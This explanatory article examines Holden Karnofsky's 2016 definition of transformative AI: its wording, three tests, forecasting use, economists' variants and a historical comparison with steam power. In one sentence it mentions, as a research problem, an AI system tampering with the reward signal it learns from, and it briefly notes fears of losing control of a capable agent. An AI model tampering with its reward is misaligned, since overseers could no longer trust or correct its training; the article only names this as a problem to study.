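# Transformative AI: the definition by impact on the scale of the industrial revolution

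## What "transformative AI" means, and the terms around it

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Holden Karnofsky wrote this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post of 6 May 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. The agricultural revolution was the shift from foraging to farming, which began roughly ten thousand years ago. The industrial revolution was the shift to powered machinery and factories, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Karnofsky offered the sentence as a rough sketch, then gave a more detailed definition that AI can meet by passing any one of three tests.

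The sentence has three working parts, and each raises its own question.

Karnofsky did not say whether "AI" means a single model, a family of models from several companies, or all the AI software in use at some date. He also did not specify how the system must work or how broad its abilities must be. A system can qualify without consciousness, emotions, or many human abilities if it can bring about major changes in the world.

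"Precipitates" means that AI brings the transition on, but large historical changes have long chains of causes. If an AI system designs a cheap new source of energy, and cheap energy then remakes the economy, someone has to decide whether the AI or the energy source caused the transition. Read literally, the definition also covers an AI system only once the transition is under way, whereas people who want to prepare for TAI would like to apply the name earlier, to a system that could set one off.

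Whether a transition is "comparable to" the agricultural or industrial revolution depends on what is measured. Both revolutions changed how much people produced, how many people there were and how they lived. A new transition might match them in output but have a much smaller effect on daily life, or the reverse.

### Ability and effect

Most names for advanced AI describe what a system can do, but "transformative AI" describes what a system does to the world. In this respect it is like "bestseller", which describes what buyers did. Anyone holding a copy of a novel can check that it has 400 pages, but nobody can verify that it is a bestseller on the morning it goes on sale. Whether it becomes one depends on the publisher's marketing and the competition as well as on the text.

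A 2023 survey by the researcher Maas sorted definitions of advanced AI into four families, according to a summary by Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for advanced AI. The families define advanced AI by its form and architecture, the path that leads to it, its general impact on society, or particular critical capabilities. TAI belongs with the definitions by impact.

Karnofsky compared TAI with three terms that describe abilities:

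- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)**, in the Wikipedia wording that Karnofsky quoted, is the intelligence of a hypothetical machine that could do any intellectual task a human being can.
- **Superintelligence**, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".
- **High-level machine intelligence** is an AI system able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

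Karnofsky meant TAI to be generally less restrictive than any of these terms, since AI that outperforms people in only a few fields might still change the world enough to count.

None of the ability terms has a single fixed definition either. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe AGI as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. That is stricter than the definition Karnofsky quoted, which does not specify how well the machine must do the task.

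### Growth, lock-in and forecasts

Many attempts to define "comparable to" use economic output. **Gross world product** is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, the global equivalent of a country's gross domestic product. Its **growth rate** is the percentage by which it increases from one year to the next, adjusted for inflation.

**Doubling time** is the number of years an economy needs to become twice as large at a steady growth rate. If output grows by *g* per cent a year, it doubles after *n* years, where

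(1 + *g*/100)^*n* = 2, so *n* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*/100).

For small *g* this comes to about 69.3 divided by *g*, which people round to 70 for easy arithmetic. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 3% in about 23. The shortcut is less accurate at high rates. At 30% a year it gives 2.3 years, while the full formula gives 2.6.

Growing ten times *faster* is easy to confuse with growing ten times *larger*. An economy growing at a steady 3% a year becomes ten times larger in about 78 years. If its growth rate jumped to 30%, the same increase would take less than nine years.

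A **general purpose technology** is one with many uses and wide spillovers, such as steam power or electricity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) identify such a technology by its wide diffusion, significant knock-on innovations and continued improvement in the core technology. They write that AI appears to have all three, but find that its effect on aggregate US productivity growth had been small up to mid-2026. A technology can therefore qualify well before it has changed the economy on the scale Karnofsky had in mind. Garfinkel, in a 2022 historical study that Convergence Analysis draws on, uses a narrower term that comes closer to that scale. "Revolutionary technologies" are the general purpose technologies that support "an especially fundamental transformation in the nature of economic production",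 such as domesticated crops and the steam engine.

Besides changing output, a transition can produce **lock-in**, a state in which institutions, values or a course of events have become very hard to change for a long time. Railway gauges are a mild case, because once a country has laid thousands of miles of track to one width, hardly anyone will pay to move the rails. Writers on AI have more serious cases in mind. In one of the transformative scenarios Convergence Analysis lists, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and then keeps an extremely stable regime in place.

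To **resolve** a forecast is to settle whether the event happened, using a rule stated in advance. Forecasters can resolve "It will rain in Leeds tomorrow" without argument if they agreed beforehand which rain gauge to read and how many millimetres count as rain. Karnofsky's post gives a probability of at least 10% that TAI would be developed within twenty years. Resolving that forecast in May 2036 will require a similar rule for deciding whether AI of that kind exists.

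### Who uses the term now

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy, which coined the definition and soon afterwards renamed itself Coefficient Giving, announced that its AI programme would change its name from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), the funder's focus on the risks of AI had led some people to think it opposed AI development or technological progress in general. The new name is meant to correct that impression and leave room for grants that pursue the benefits of AI. The programme's priorities did not change, and the vast majority of the work it funds still aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

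AI-safety researchers mostly use Karnofsky's sentence or something close to it. The *Transformative AI* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for these researchers, reproduces the sentence and the three tests. It also distinguishes "AGI" and "superintelligence", which refer to specific capabilities, from "transformative AI", which refers to effects on the global economy, state power and international security.

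Other definitions differ on whether AI must actually cause the change and whether they compare that change to the industrial revolution. Convergence Analysis quotes the research organisation Epoch, which defines TAI as AI that "if deployed widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial ...". A system sitting unused in a laboratory could therefore meet Epoch's definition, but on a literal reading it could not meet Karnofsky's. In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who later divided the concept into graded levels, wrote of AI with the *potential* to lead to "practically irreversible change" across most important aspects of life, without the historical comparison. Convergence Analysis's own definition also requires irreversible changes, broad enough to affect all of society, but the AI must actually cause them.

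Economists took up the term later. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto have done much to spread it. Korinek launched an Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at Virginia in August 2025, according to the Richmond Fed.

*The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), a first draft of a research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, starts from Karnofsky's definition and separates TAI, which concerns outcomes, from AGI, which concerns the technology. It also credits Karnofsky with a condition that his 2016 definition does not contain, that the transition happens much faster than the earlier revolutions did.

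Economists have continued to mention speed since then. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection of essays on the economics of transformative AI, is about technology that could bring change comparable to the Industrial Revolution "but with far greater speed and scope". In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement organised by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek with Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluator METR. Its central warning, as given in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), is that the economic change from AI could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and take far less time. Fortune (2026) printed the statement's three points, the last of which calls for understanding "the economics of transformative AI".

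Some economists have replaced the historical comparison with a number. In the 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors doubted that any one indicator would show a sharp boundary for TAI and preferred to watch many. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, is a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper that *Communications of the ACM* published in 2026. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines TAI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, so it rises when an economy gets more out of the same labour and capital. A different threshold is common among forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of that field,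 cites Karnofsky's definition and notes that people often turn it into either a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour.

Trammell and Korinek build their definition from the theory of production. For them TAI is AI that makes capital (machines, buildings, software) a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. At present the two need each other: extra machines are of limited use without people to work with them, so the scarcer factor, labour, holds output back. Sustained growth then depends on technology that makes each worker more productive, which in the developed world has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. The extreme opposite case is perfect substitution, where output is

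*Y* = *AK* + *BL*.

Here *K* is the stock of capital, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* measure how productive each is. Machines can now do everything workers do, including building more machines, and *A* becomes the number of machines one machine can build in a year. Output grows as machines multiply, even if the number of workers never changes. Labour's share of income, *BL*/(*AK* + *BL*), falls towards zero as *K* rises. This definition is based on a change in how the economy works, which under standard assumptions makes growth accelerate radically.

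Some economists use the same term for a level of ability. NBER held a conference on transformative AI at Stanford in September 2025 and collected sixteen studies from it in a volume. In the introduction, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall asking the contributors to assume that the technology exists and work out what follows in their own areas. One description they offered was a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They explain it as millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest human minds in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any person. Because the contributors were studying economic effects, a definition that already included those effects would have been of little use.

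*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, gives both kinds of definition. It first defines TAI as a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans and thereby, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. The next sentence quotes Karnofsky's definition as though it described the same thing. But the paper's own definition would be met once machines had that ability, even if nobody had yet put them to work, whereas Karnofsky's requires a transition and sets no minimum for the tasks machines can perform.

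## Why Open Philanthropy defined AI by its impact

Open Philanthropy published its first look at AI in August 2015 on the website of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) used a term based on ability, "high-level machine intelligence", which it took from Müller and Bostrom, who had surveyed AI researchers about it. The report focused on the danger that people would lose control of a very capable agent whose goals conflicted with their own.

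Among its reasons for doubt, GiveWell mentioned that an AI system might read scientific papers and propose experiments while having no skill at strategy or persuasion, a case the borrowed term did not cover. Such narrower systems could change the world significantly before fully general AI existed, and the risks might then look quite different. Nine months later, Karnofsky used almost the same system as an example of AI that could be transformative without being AGI.

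Karnofsky was at first sceptical about risks from advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls first encountering the idea in 2007 and guessing that the relevant experts had strong reasons to be unconcerned. As he got to know AI researchers better, he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. Open Philanthropy therefore had no expert consensus to rely on when it decided which developments in AI deserved its money.

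### The argument for an impact-based category

Karnofsky's post of May 2016 reaches the definition through an argument about how to choose causes. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. A cause is more important if it affects more people, and affects them more deeply.
2. A funder looking for rare, very large successes should ask what the most extreme outcome in a cause would be, even if that outcome is unlikely.
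3. The largest developments in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, are a natural yardstick for extreme outcomes.
4. AI could bring about a change of that size.
5. The category of AI most worth a funder's attention is therefore AI with effects of that size.

Open Philanthropy judged causes by three criteria: importance, neglectedness (how little other people are doing) and tractability (how much good extra work could do). Judging importance by the effect on people favours a definition by impact, because two equally clever machines might affect very different numbers of people, and a funder would want to tell them apart.

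The interest in extreme outcomes comes from "hits-based giving", an approach Open Philanthropy had described in April 2016. Suppose one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while another $1 million grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The second grant also prevents 500 deaths in expectation (0.1 × 5,000), so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible gain was large enough. Coefficient Giving still expects a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

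Expected values are hard to calculate when nobody knows the probabilities, so Open Philanthropy used the best plausible outcome as a rough proxy for importance. This proxy ignores probability, so a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone alive would rank above nearly any other. Karnofsky had argued against "Pascal's Mugging", in which a huge imagined benefit is supposed to justify acting on a probability that nobody can estimate. Open Philanthropy could use extreme outcomes to decide where to look, but it still needed some estimate of how likely they were.

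For causes in US policy, Open Philanthropy had considered changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought some causes called for a larger scale. He suggested asking whether anything in the cause could compare with the most significant developments in history, and he expected the answer usually to be no. In a footnote to the post, Open Philanthropy says it is "relatively uncontroversial" among people who have studied the matter that the agricultural and industrial revolutions permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

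Karnofsky also thought it a mistake to dismiss another change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions as unprecedented or impossible, since those two had happened within about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. An average of one every 5,000 years would give any twenty-year period a chance of only about 0.4%. Karnofsky said that each revolution sped up innovation and growth, and so arguably made further transitions more likely. But two cases are far too few to show how much more likely, and a figure as high as 10% needs evidence about AI itself.

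### Whether the yardstick favoured AI

Karnofsky observed that new technologies and ideas, developed through applied human intelligence, largely drove the agricultural and industrial revolutions. AI is an obvious candidate to drive a third because it might add to the intelligence available for such work. For the same reason, readers may suspect that Open Philanthropy chose its definition to suit a conclusion it had already reached.

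Karnofsky's 2016 post listed other developments that might be transformative in principle, including a much greater ability to modify the human body and brain, extremely cheap and clean energy, radically improved manufacturing, and progress in social science that would let people design far more effective institutions. The list also included things other than inventions, such as pandemics, worst-case climate change, and dramatic shifts in geopolitics or cultural values. The definition is therefore based on the size of a change, whatever its cause and whether it is good or bad.

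He doubted that most of these were much more likely than TAI over the next twenty years. Pandemics were the main exception, and Open Philanthropy already worked on them. AI stood out to him because the field was moving fast, a few more breakthroughs might plausibly be enough, and nobody could point to a clear obstacle. By contrast, he could identify several hard steps in growing meat from stem cells, some of them slowed by long experiments and regulation.

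The comparison was uneven, though. Karnofsky had spent much of a year on the prospects for AI, with help from AI researchers. For the wider list he relied on informal conversations and general reading, and he said he had not investigated many of the entries to his satisfaction. AI also had an advantage because Karnofsky thought that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could speed up almost any of the other developments on the list, in which case a breakthrough in energy or medicine might also count as an effect of AI.

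Transformative AI would be enormously important by definition, because AI counts as transformative only if its effects are enormous. This is not enough to justify spending money on AI unless such AI is also reasonably likely to arrive and a funder can do something about it.

Ben Garfinkel challenged the second half of that claim in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), arguing that a technology can change the world enormously without giving anyone much influence over how the change turns out. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could probably have done little that would foreseeably affect the world today. Garfinkel argued that someone trying to improve the long-term future needs leverage, which means finding something that could go either way and whose outcome will last.

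This is a good objection to funding work on a change because of its size alone, but Karnofsky had other reasons. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post from the same month, he wrote that tractability had long been his biggest reservation, since TAI might well be more than a century away. He changed his mind because he now took seriously the possibility that it would arrive within twenty years, and because he had come across technical problems that researchers could already work on, such as how to stop an AI system from tampering with the reward signal it learns from. He also thought that the difference between the best and worst imaginable outcomes of TAI was unusually large, which is part of what Garfinkel meant by leverage. Garfinkel himself was fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance, partly because so few people were doing it.

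### A funder's category and a scientific one

TAI groups systems by the scale of their effects, much as "weed" groups plants that gardeners want to remove. The word "weed" is less useful to botanists, since dandelions and bindweed are not closely related and studying one reveals little about the other. Similarly, an automated scientist, a workforce of software agents and a surveillance network could all count as TAI but might have nothing else in common. Their dangers also differ. Karnofsky noted in the companion post that the idea of a globally catastrophic accident makes sense only for some of the systems he would call transformative.

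Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly, make a more general criticism in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay on AI Snake Oil. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a property of the state of the world, because it depends as much on how people choose to use AI as on the AI itself. For example, whether an AI system can outdo a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They grant that such a definition suits anyone interested in AI's impacts, but object that it offers no way to anticipate them. This objection applies more strongly to Karnofsky's definition than to OpenAI's, because Karnofsky's does not mention ability at all.

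The size of the required impact is also inexact. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, compares four definitions of TAI. Horowitz's covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, and Dafoe's covers AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find Karnofsky's definition, and a similar one by Zhang and Dafoe, more specific because both refer to the industrial revolution. But they think it is still unclear what "comparable" would mean.

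Open Philanthropy accepted some vagueness in its definition to avoid other arguments. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long forecast of TAI for the funder, explained why in a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of an AI-safety podcast. She said that when advanced AI came up, people would ask whether it would have feelings or be able to love, and debate whether it would be a single unified program or something more spread out, like the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy wanted to point at what could be intensely good or bad about AI without settling these questions first. Karnofsky had left consciousness out of the definition in 2016 for a similar reason.

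Cotra agreed with Filan that the definition was not concrete. For planning, she and her colleagues often pictured a more specific case, in which one deep learning model, or a cluster of similar ones, automated enough tasks to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Disputes about AI's abilities have since become worse. In her 2026 essay *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner says that serious people have several times declared AGI achieved since April 2025, while others think it is a decade or more away. She attributes the confusion to AI's uneven progress. The best systems now meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, whereas machines that had improved smoothly at everything might have met the various definitions at about the same time. This supports Open Philanthropy's decision to avoid the term. But while Karnofsky's definition specifies a drastic change without saying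 what would trigger it, Toner advises people who expect such a change to name the milestone they think will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research.

A later Open Philanthropy reading list described TAI in terms of ability as well as impact, as systems that "could match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. An AI system that transformed the economy through a few narrow skills might not meet that description.

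### The claim of at least 10% by 2036

Karnofsky used the definition to forecast the probability of transformative AI within twenty years. He called his estimate moderately robust, meaning that he was fairly but not highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would produce a probability of at least 10%. He was highly confident that such an investigation would produce a probability of at least 1%.

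Karnofsky drew some of his evidence from surveys. The one he considered most useful was by Müller and Bostrom, who asked researchers for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that many answers were off the cuff, and he gave more weight to long discussions with three researchers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were working with three others on a list of the core problems AI had yet to solve. The list did not seem especially long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined views pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

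Outsiders could not check much of this because the list was unpublished and the conversations were mostly undocumented. The three main advisers were close friends of Karnofsky's, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. He did not expect the post to be highly convincing to others. But he insisted that 10% was more than a polite way of admitting ignorance. By comparison, he gave a probability of 5% or less to stem-cell meat competing with ordinary meat within twenty years, and the same to an extremely effective drug against a broad range of cancers.

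The breadth of the definition made the 10% easier to support. If every case of high-level machine intelligence would also be a case of TAI, then

P(TAI) ≥ P(high-level machine intelligence),

and a survey about the narrower event gives a minimum for the broader one. Karnofsky also said it was important to his view that there were many possible paths to TAI, some of which did not require copying most of what human brains do. To see why this matters, suppose there are three independent paths, each with a 4% chance of success within twenty years (the numbers are invented). The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. If the same obstacle could block all three, the total is lower, but it cannot fall below the 4% for a single path.

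The inequality holds only if machines with broad abilities would transform the world. Karnofsky thought this likely but not certain. One exception he mentioned was a machine that could do people's jobs but cost too much to be worth using, which he considered a minor problem because computing usually gets cheaper quickly. TAI requires less ability than high-level machine intelligence but more impact, and the impact requirement lowers its probability.

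The twenty-year window reflected a funder's needs. Philanthropy often takes decades to pay off, so Karnofsky regarded anything that might happen within twenty years as urgent. He thought the stakes of TAI were more than high enough to justify making it a priority, even with only a 10% chance that it would matter in that time. If the chance had been negligible, AI would probably still have been an Open Philanthropy focus area, but a lower priority. Cotra told Filan that if TAI had looked plausible only in 40 to 80 years, the funder would have turned to slower work, such as programmes for high-school students, and talked much less about AI in particular.

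A year later, Dewey (2017), the Open Philanthropy officer in charge of this area, gave a fixed deadline of 2036 in the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. The fixed date was meant to keep the forecast from remaining "twenty years away" every time someone repeated it.

### Confusion with the "fourth industrial revolution"

By 2019, Open Philanthropy had found that most people unfamiliar with its work misunderstood the definition. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, attributed this partly to the popularity of the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change.

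The theme of the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting in January 2016, less than four months before Karnofsky's post, was "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution". In *What is the theme of Davos 2016?*, Chantanayingyong (2015) wrote that the earlier industrial revolutions brought new forms of power generation, mass production and information processing, and that the fourth would build on the mobile internet, cheap sensors and AI.

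By this count, the spread of computers was also an industrial revolution. A reader who counts this way could take "comparable to the industrial revolution" to mean a change about as large as the one computers brought, a much lower bar than Karnofsky intended, because he meant the original revolution. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment to show how much larger the original revolution was than the second and third, but did not change the wording of the definition.

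The misunderstanding also makes the forecast sound less bold than it was. A 10% chance that AI would matter as much as computers by 2036 would have struck many people in 2019 as far too low. Muehlhauser described Open Philanthropy's actual claim as "very contentious".

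## The three tests of 2016, and what it takes for AI to "precipitate" a transition

Karnofsky thought his one-sentence definition left "a great deal of room for judgment", so he added a second one with three tests, and AI has to pass only one of them. He did not name the tests, so the labels below are only for convenience.

- **The research test.** AI can do, without human help, everything that scientists would need to do to develop some other technology or group of technologies. In time, that technology must also be "widely credited" as the "most significant driver" of a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
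- **The jobs test.** AI can perform, unaided, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or for over 50% of total world wages, or both. It can do so at costs "in the same range as what it would cost to employ humans".
- **The AI-technology test.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other "AI-centric technology" becomes advanced enough to be the most significant driver of a transition of that size.

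Karnofsky admitted that this was still far from precise, but he used the three tests in the rest of his post wherever detail mattered, so his forecast of at least 10% is based on them. He also hoped they would help people imagine how to judge in the future whether transformative AI had arrived.

### What each test requires

To pass the research test, AI must be able to do everything that scientists would have to do to develop the technology, but it does not have to work alone in practice. Karnofsky thought that such systems might make faster progress with human scientists than by themselves. He required the ability to work unaided to clearly distinguish the AI he had in mind from the AI of 2016.

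That line would be hard to draw in a real laboratory. If a team of people and machines invents a new source of energy, someone has to judge whether the machines could have done it alone, since nobody is likely to repeat the project without the people. It is also unclear what counts as a scientist's function. An AI system might choose the question, design the experiments and interpret the results while a technician handles the equipment.

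The rest of the research test concerns what happens to the technology afterwards, so it can only be judged in hindsight. Suppose AI designs a cheap new battery in 2030. Whether the AI passes depends on how the battery changes the world over the following decades and, because the technology must be "widely credited", on how much credit historians and economists then give it. The AI-technology test doesn't include that phrase, so the technology must actually be the main driver, whatever people believe about it.

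Read literally, the research test requires only that AI be *capable* of developing the technology, so a system that could have invented the battery would pass even if human chemists had invented it first. Karnofsky cannot have intended this, because he later describes the test as covering AI "used to speed research on some other transformative technology".

The jobs test is a condition on ability and price, with no mention of a transition. People could in principle check it as soon as a system existed, by giving it the work. Fixing the list of tasks at 2016 helps, because otherwise the list would change as people left automated work for new occupations.

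Counting jobs and counting wages can give very different results. In a world of 100 workers where 80 earn $5,000 a year and 20 earn $50,000, total wages are $1.4 million. AI that could do the work of the 20 higher earners would cover a fifth of the jobs but about 71% of the wages, while AI that could do the work of the other 80 would cover four-fifths of the jobs but about 29% of the wages. Either would pass the test, the first on wages and the second on jobs. Much of the world's low-paid work is physical, so software without robots would probably reach the wage threshold first, if it reached either.

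Whether AI meets the cost condition depends on whose wages it is compared with. A machine that does an hour's work for $10 would save money for an employer in Zurich, but not for a farm that pays its workers $3 a day.

Karnofsky's wording, tasks that "account for the majority of full-time jobs", also leaves some doubt about how to count tasks. It could fit an AI that does every task in 60% of jobs or one that does 60% of the tasks in every job, although "unaided" suggests whole jobs. If AI could do whole jobs, employers could replace most of their workers. If it could do only part of each job, they would still need people in every occupation, and output per worker could rise to at most 2.5 times its current level (1/0.4), assuming that all tasks take equally long.

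Karnofsky included a condition on ability in a definition about impact because he thought that AI meeting it would probably be enough for a major economic transformation. He also expected such AI to far surpass people in some fields, and so to have a good chance of passing one of the other tests. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, similarly argues that if AI ultimately supplants human labour in most domains, it would likely "catalyze" a period of change whose closest analogues are the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. But the jobs test requires only that AI could do the work, not that it has taken it over. Garfinkel also observes that the transformations brought by general purpose technologies typically unfold very gradually, because of frictions and barriers. AI could therefore pass the jobs test long before any transition.

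Whether a system passes the AI-technology test depends on how large a change it drives, not on how capable it is. Karnofsky's two examples are political and military, and how large their effects would have to be is a separate question.

| Test | What AI must be able to do | What must happen in the world | When people could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | All the necessary work of scientists in developing some other technology | That technology becomes widely credited as the main driver of a transition | After the transition, once opinion has settled |
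| Jobs | The tasks behind most 2016 jobs, or over half of 2016 wages, at similar cost | Nothing | As soon as the system exists |
| AI technology | No minimum | The technology is the main driver of a transition | Once the transition is well under way |

### Passing one definition and failing the other

Karnofsky wrote that neither of his definitions "strictly implies the other", though he thought anything passing one of the three tests would quite likely satisfy the one-sentence definition too. Cases that meet either definition but not the other are easy to construct.

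If a company built software and robots in 2035 that could do most of the world's 2016 jobs at about the price of human labour, the machines would pass the jobs test as soon as they were finished. But if governments feared mass unemployment and banned the machines from paid work, and the ban held, no transition would follow and the machines would never meet the one-sentence definition.

Suppose physicists would need 60 years to develop cheap fusion power without AI. AI does 95% of the work almost at once, but it can't do the remaining 5%, a necessary step that takes the physicists three years at their old pace. Fusion then changes the economy as much as coal did. AI has brought the transition forward by 57 years, and many people would say that AI precipitated it. Yet the AI fails all three tests, because it could not do *all* the scientists' necessary work, it cannot do most jobs, and fusion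 is not an AI-centred technology.

If people must still do a fraction *h* of a project at the old pace, AI can make the project at most 1/*h* times faster, or 20 times here. AI can therefore speed up research greatly and still fail a test that requires it to do everything. This is a problem for Karnofsky, who wanted to include AI that accelerates a few very important areas of science but remains limited in others.

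### Four meanings of "precipitates"

Whether AI precipitated the fusion transition depends on the verb, which could mean at least four things:

- **Necessary condition:** the transition would not have happened without AI.
- **Trigger:** AI sets off a change for which the other conditions are already in place, as a match sets fire to dry grass.
- **Largest contributor:** AI accounts for more of the change than any other single factor.
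- **Common input:** many of the changes that make up the transition draw on AI, as most modern industries draw on electricity.

AI was not a necessary condition in the fusion case, since the physicists would have succeeded eventually without it. It was arguably the trigger, because it explains why the transition began when it did. Fusion itself was the largest contributor. AI was also not a common input, since it was used on only one project.

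"Precipitates" has to mean more than "is necessary for", or too many things would qualify. A transition led by AI would be impossible without electricity or arithmetic, but nobody would say that arithmetic precipitated it.

The common-input reading is nearly as loose. One critic of the definition notes that the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, and that so much later growth would have been impossible without software. If being an important input to growth is enough to precipitate a transition, software may already have done so, which is plainly not what Karnofsky meant.

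Karnofsky's wording supports reading "precipitate" as being the largest contributor, since the research test and the AI-technology test both contain the phrase "most significant driver". In the research test, however, the driver is the technology that AI helped to invent, so AI contributes to the transition indirectly.

Open Philanthropy's later clarification is closer to the idea of a trigger. In a footnote to his 2019 note, Muehlhauser explained that the funder saw a decent chance that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution within the next few decades, though the full impact might come later. He compared this to the industrial revolution itself, whose eventual effect may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810 even though most of it was still to come.

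A trigger is hard to identify when the technology keeps improving. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a forum post about which events to forecast, gives a hypothetical example in which the AI of 2025 would take ten years to cause a transition if progress stopped there, while the AI of 2026 would take only one. The 2026 systems cause the transition, but the 2025 systems were already capable of causing one. Counting the 2025 systems as transformative means the term no longer identifies the systems that matter most, but excluding them means they fail to qualify only because better systems arrived a year later. The post also calls it "weird" that whether an AI counts as transformative depends on other facts about the world as well as on the AI.

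### What steam contributed to the industrial revolution

Steam power is a good test of these readings because people associate it closely with the industrial revolution. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, Kishtainy (2025) still attributes the economic significance of the First Industrial Revolution to steam, but also reports that steam's measured effect was slower and smaller than economists used to believe.

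That measurement is the work of the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting, a method that divides growth among its sources. A technology can raise output per worker because workers have more of the equipment, or because the equipment becomes better or cheaper. For stationary steam engines the calculation was roughly

contribution = (steam's share of national income × growth in steam power per worker) + (annual saving from cheaper steam power, as a percentage of GDP).

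Between 1850 and 1870, income from steam engines made up 1.2% of national income, and steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year. The extra engines therefore added 0.012 × 5.2, or about 0.06 percentage points, to annual growth. Cheaper steam power saved the economy 1.2% of GDP over the twenty years, which is another 0.06 points a year. Railways, which Crafts also counted as steam technology, added 0.26 points, for a total of 0.38.

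| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in British output per worker (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Over the seventy years to 1830, these contributions raised output per worker by only about 1% in total. Steam's contribution peaked 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by about 0.4% a year from 1780 to 1831 and about 1.15% a year from 1831 to 1873. Steam therefore supplied roughly a twentieth of the growth in the earlier period and about a third at its peak. Crafts concluded that "at no time is its impact large enough to dominate."

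Steam contributed so little at first because Britain had so few engines. In 1830 steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power, and engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. The early low-pressure engines burned a lot of coal, and water power was still good value for many purposes. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services outside transport hardly used it.

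Steam might still have mattered indirectly, by making other inventions possible. Crafts found little sign of this before 1850. Inventors had originally developed the major advances in textile machinery for other forms of power, and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into industrial centres. The indirect effects may have been much more important after 1850, which would increase steam's total impact without making it happen any earlier.

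If "precipitates" means "contributes most to", steam did not precipitate the industrial revolution in its early decades. At its peak, steam accounted for a third of productivity growth and might have been the largest single contributor, but Crafts did not rank it against every other source of growth. Steam was never a common input to the whole economy before 1870.

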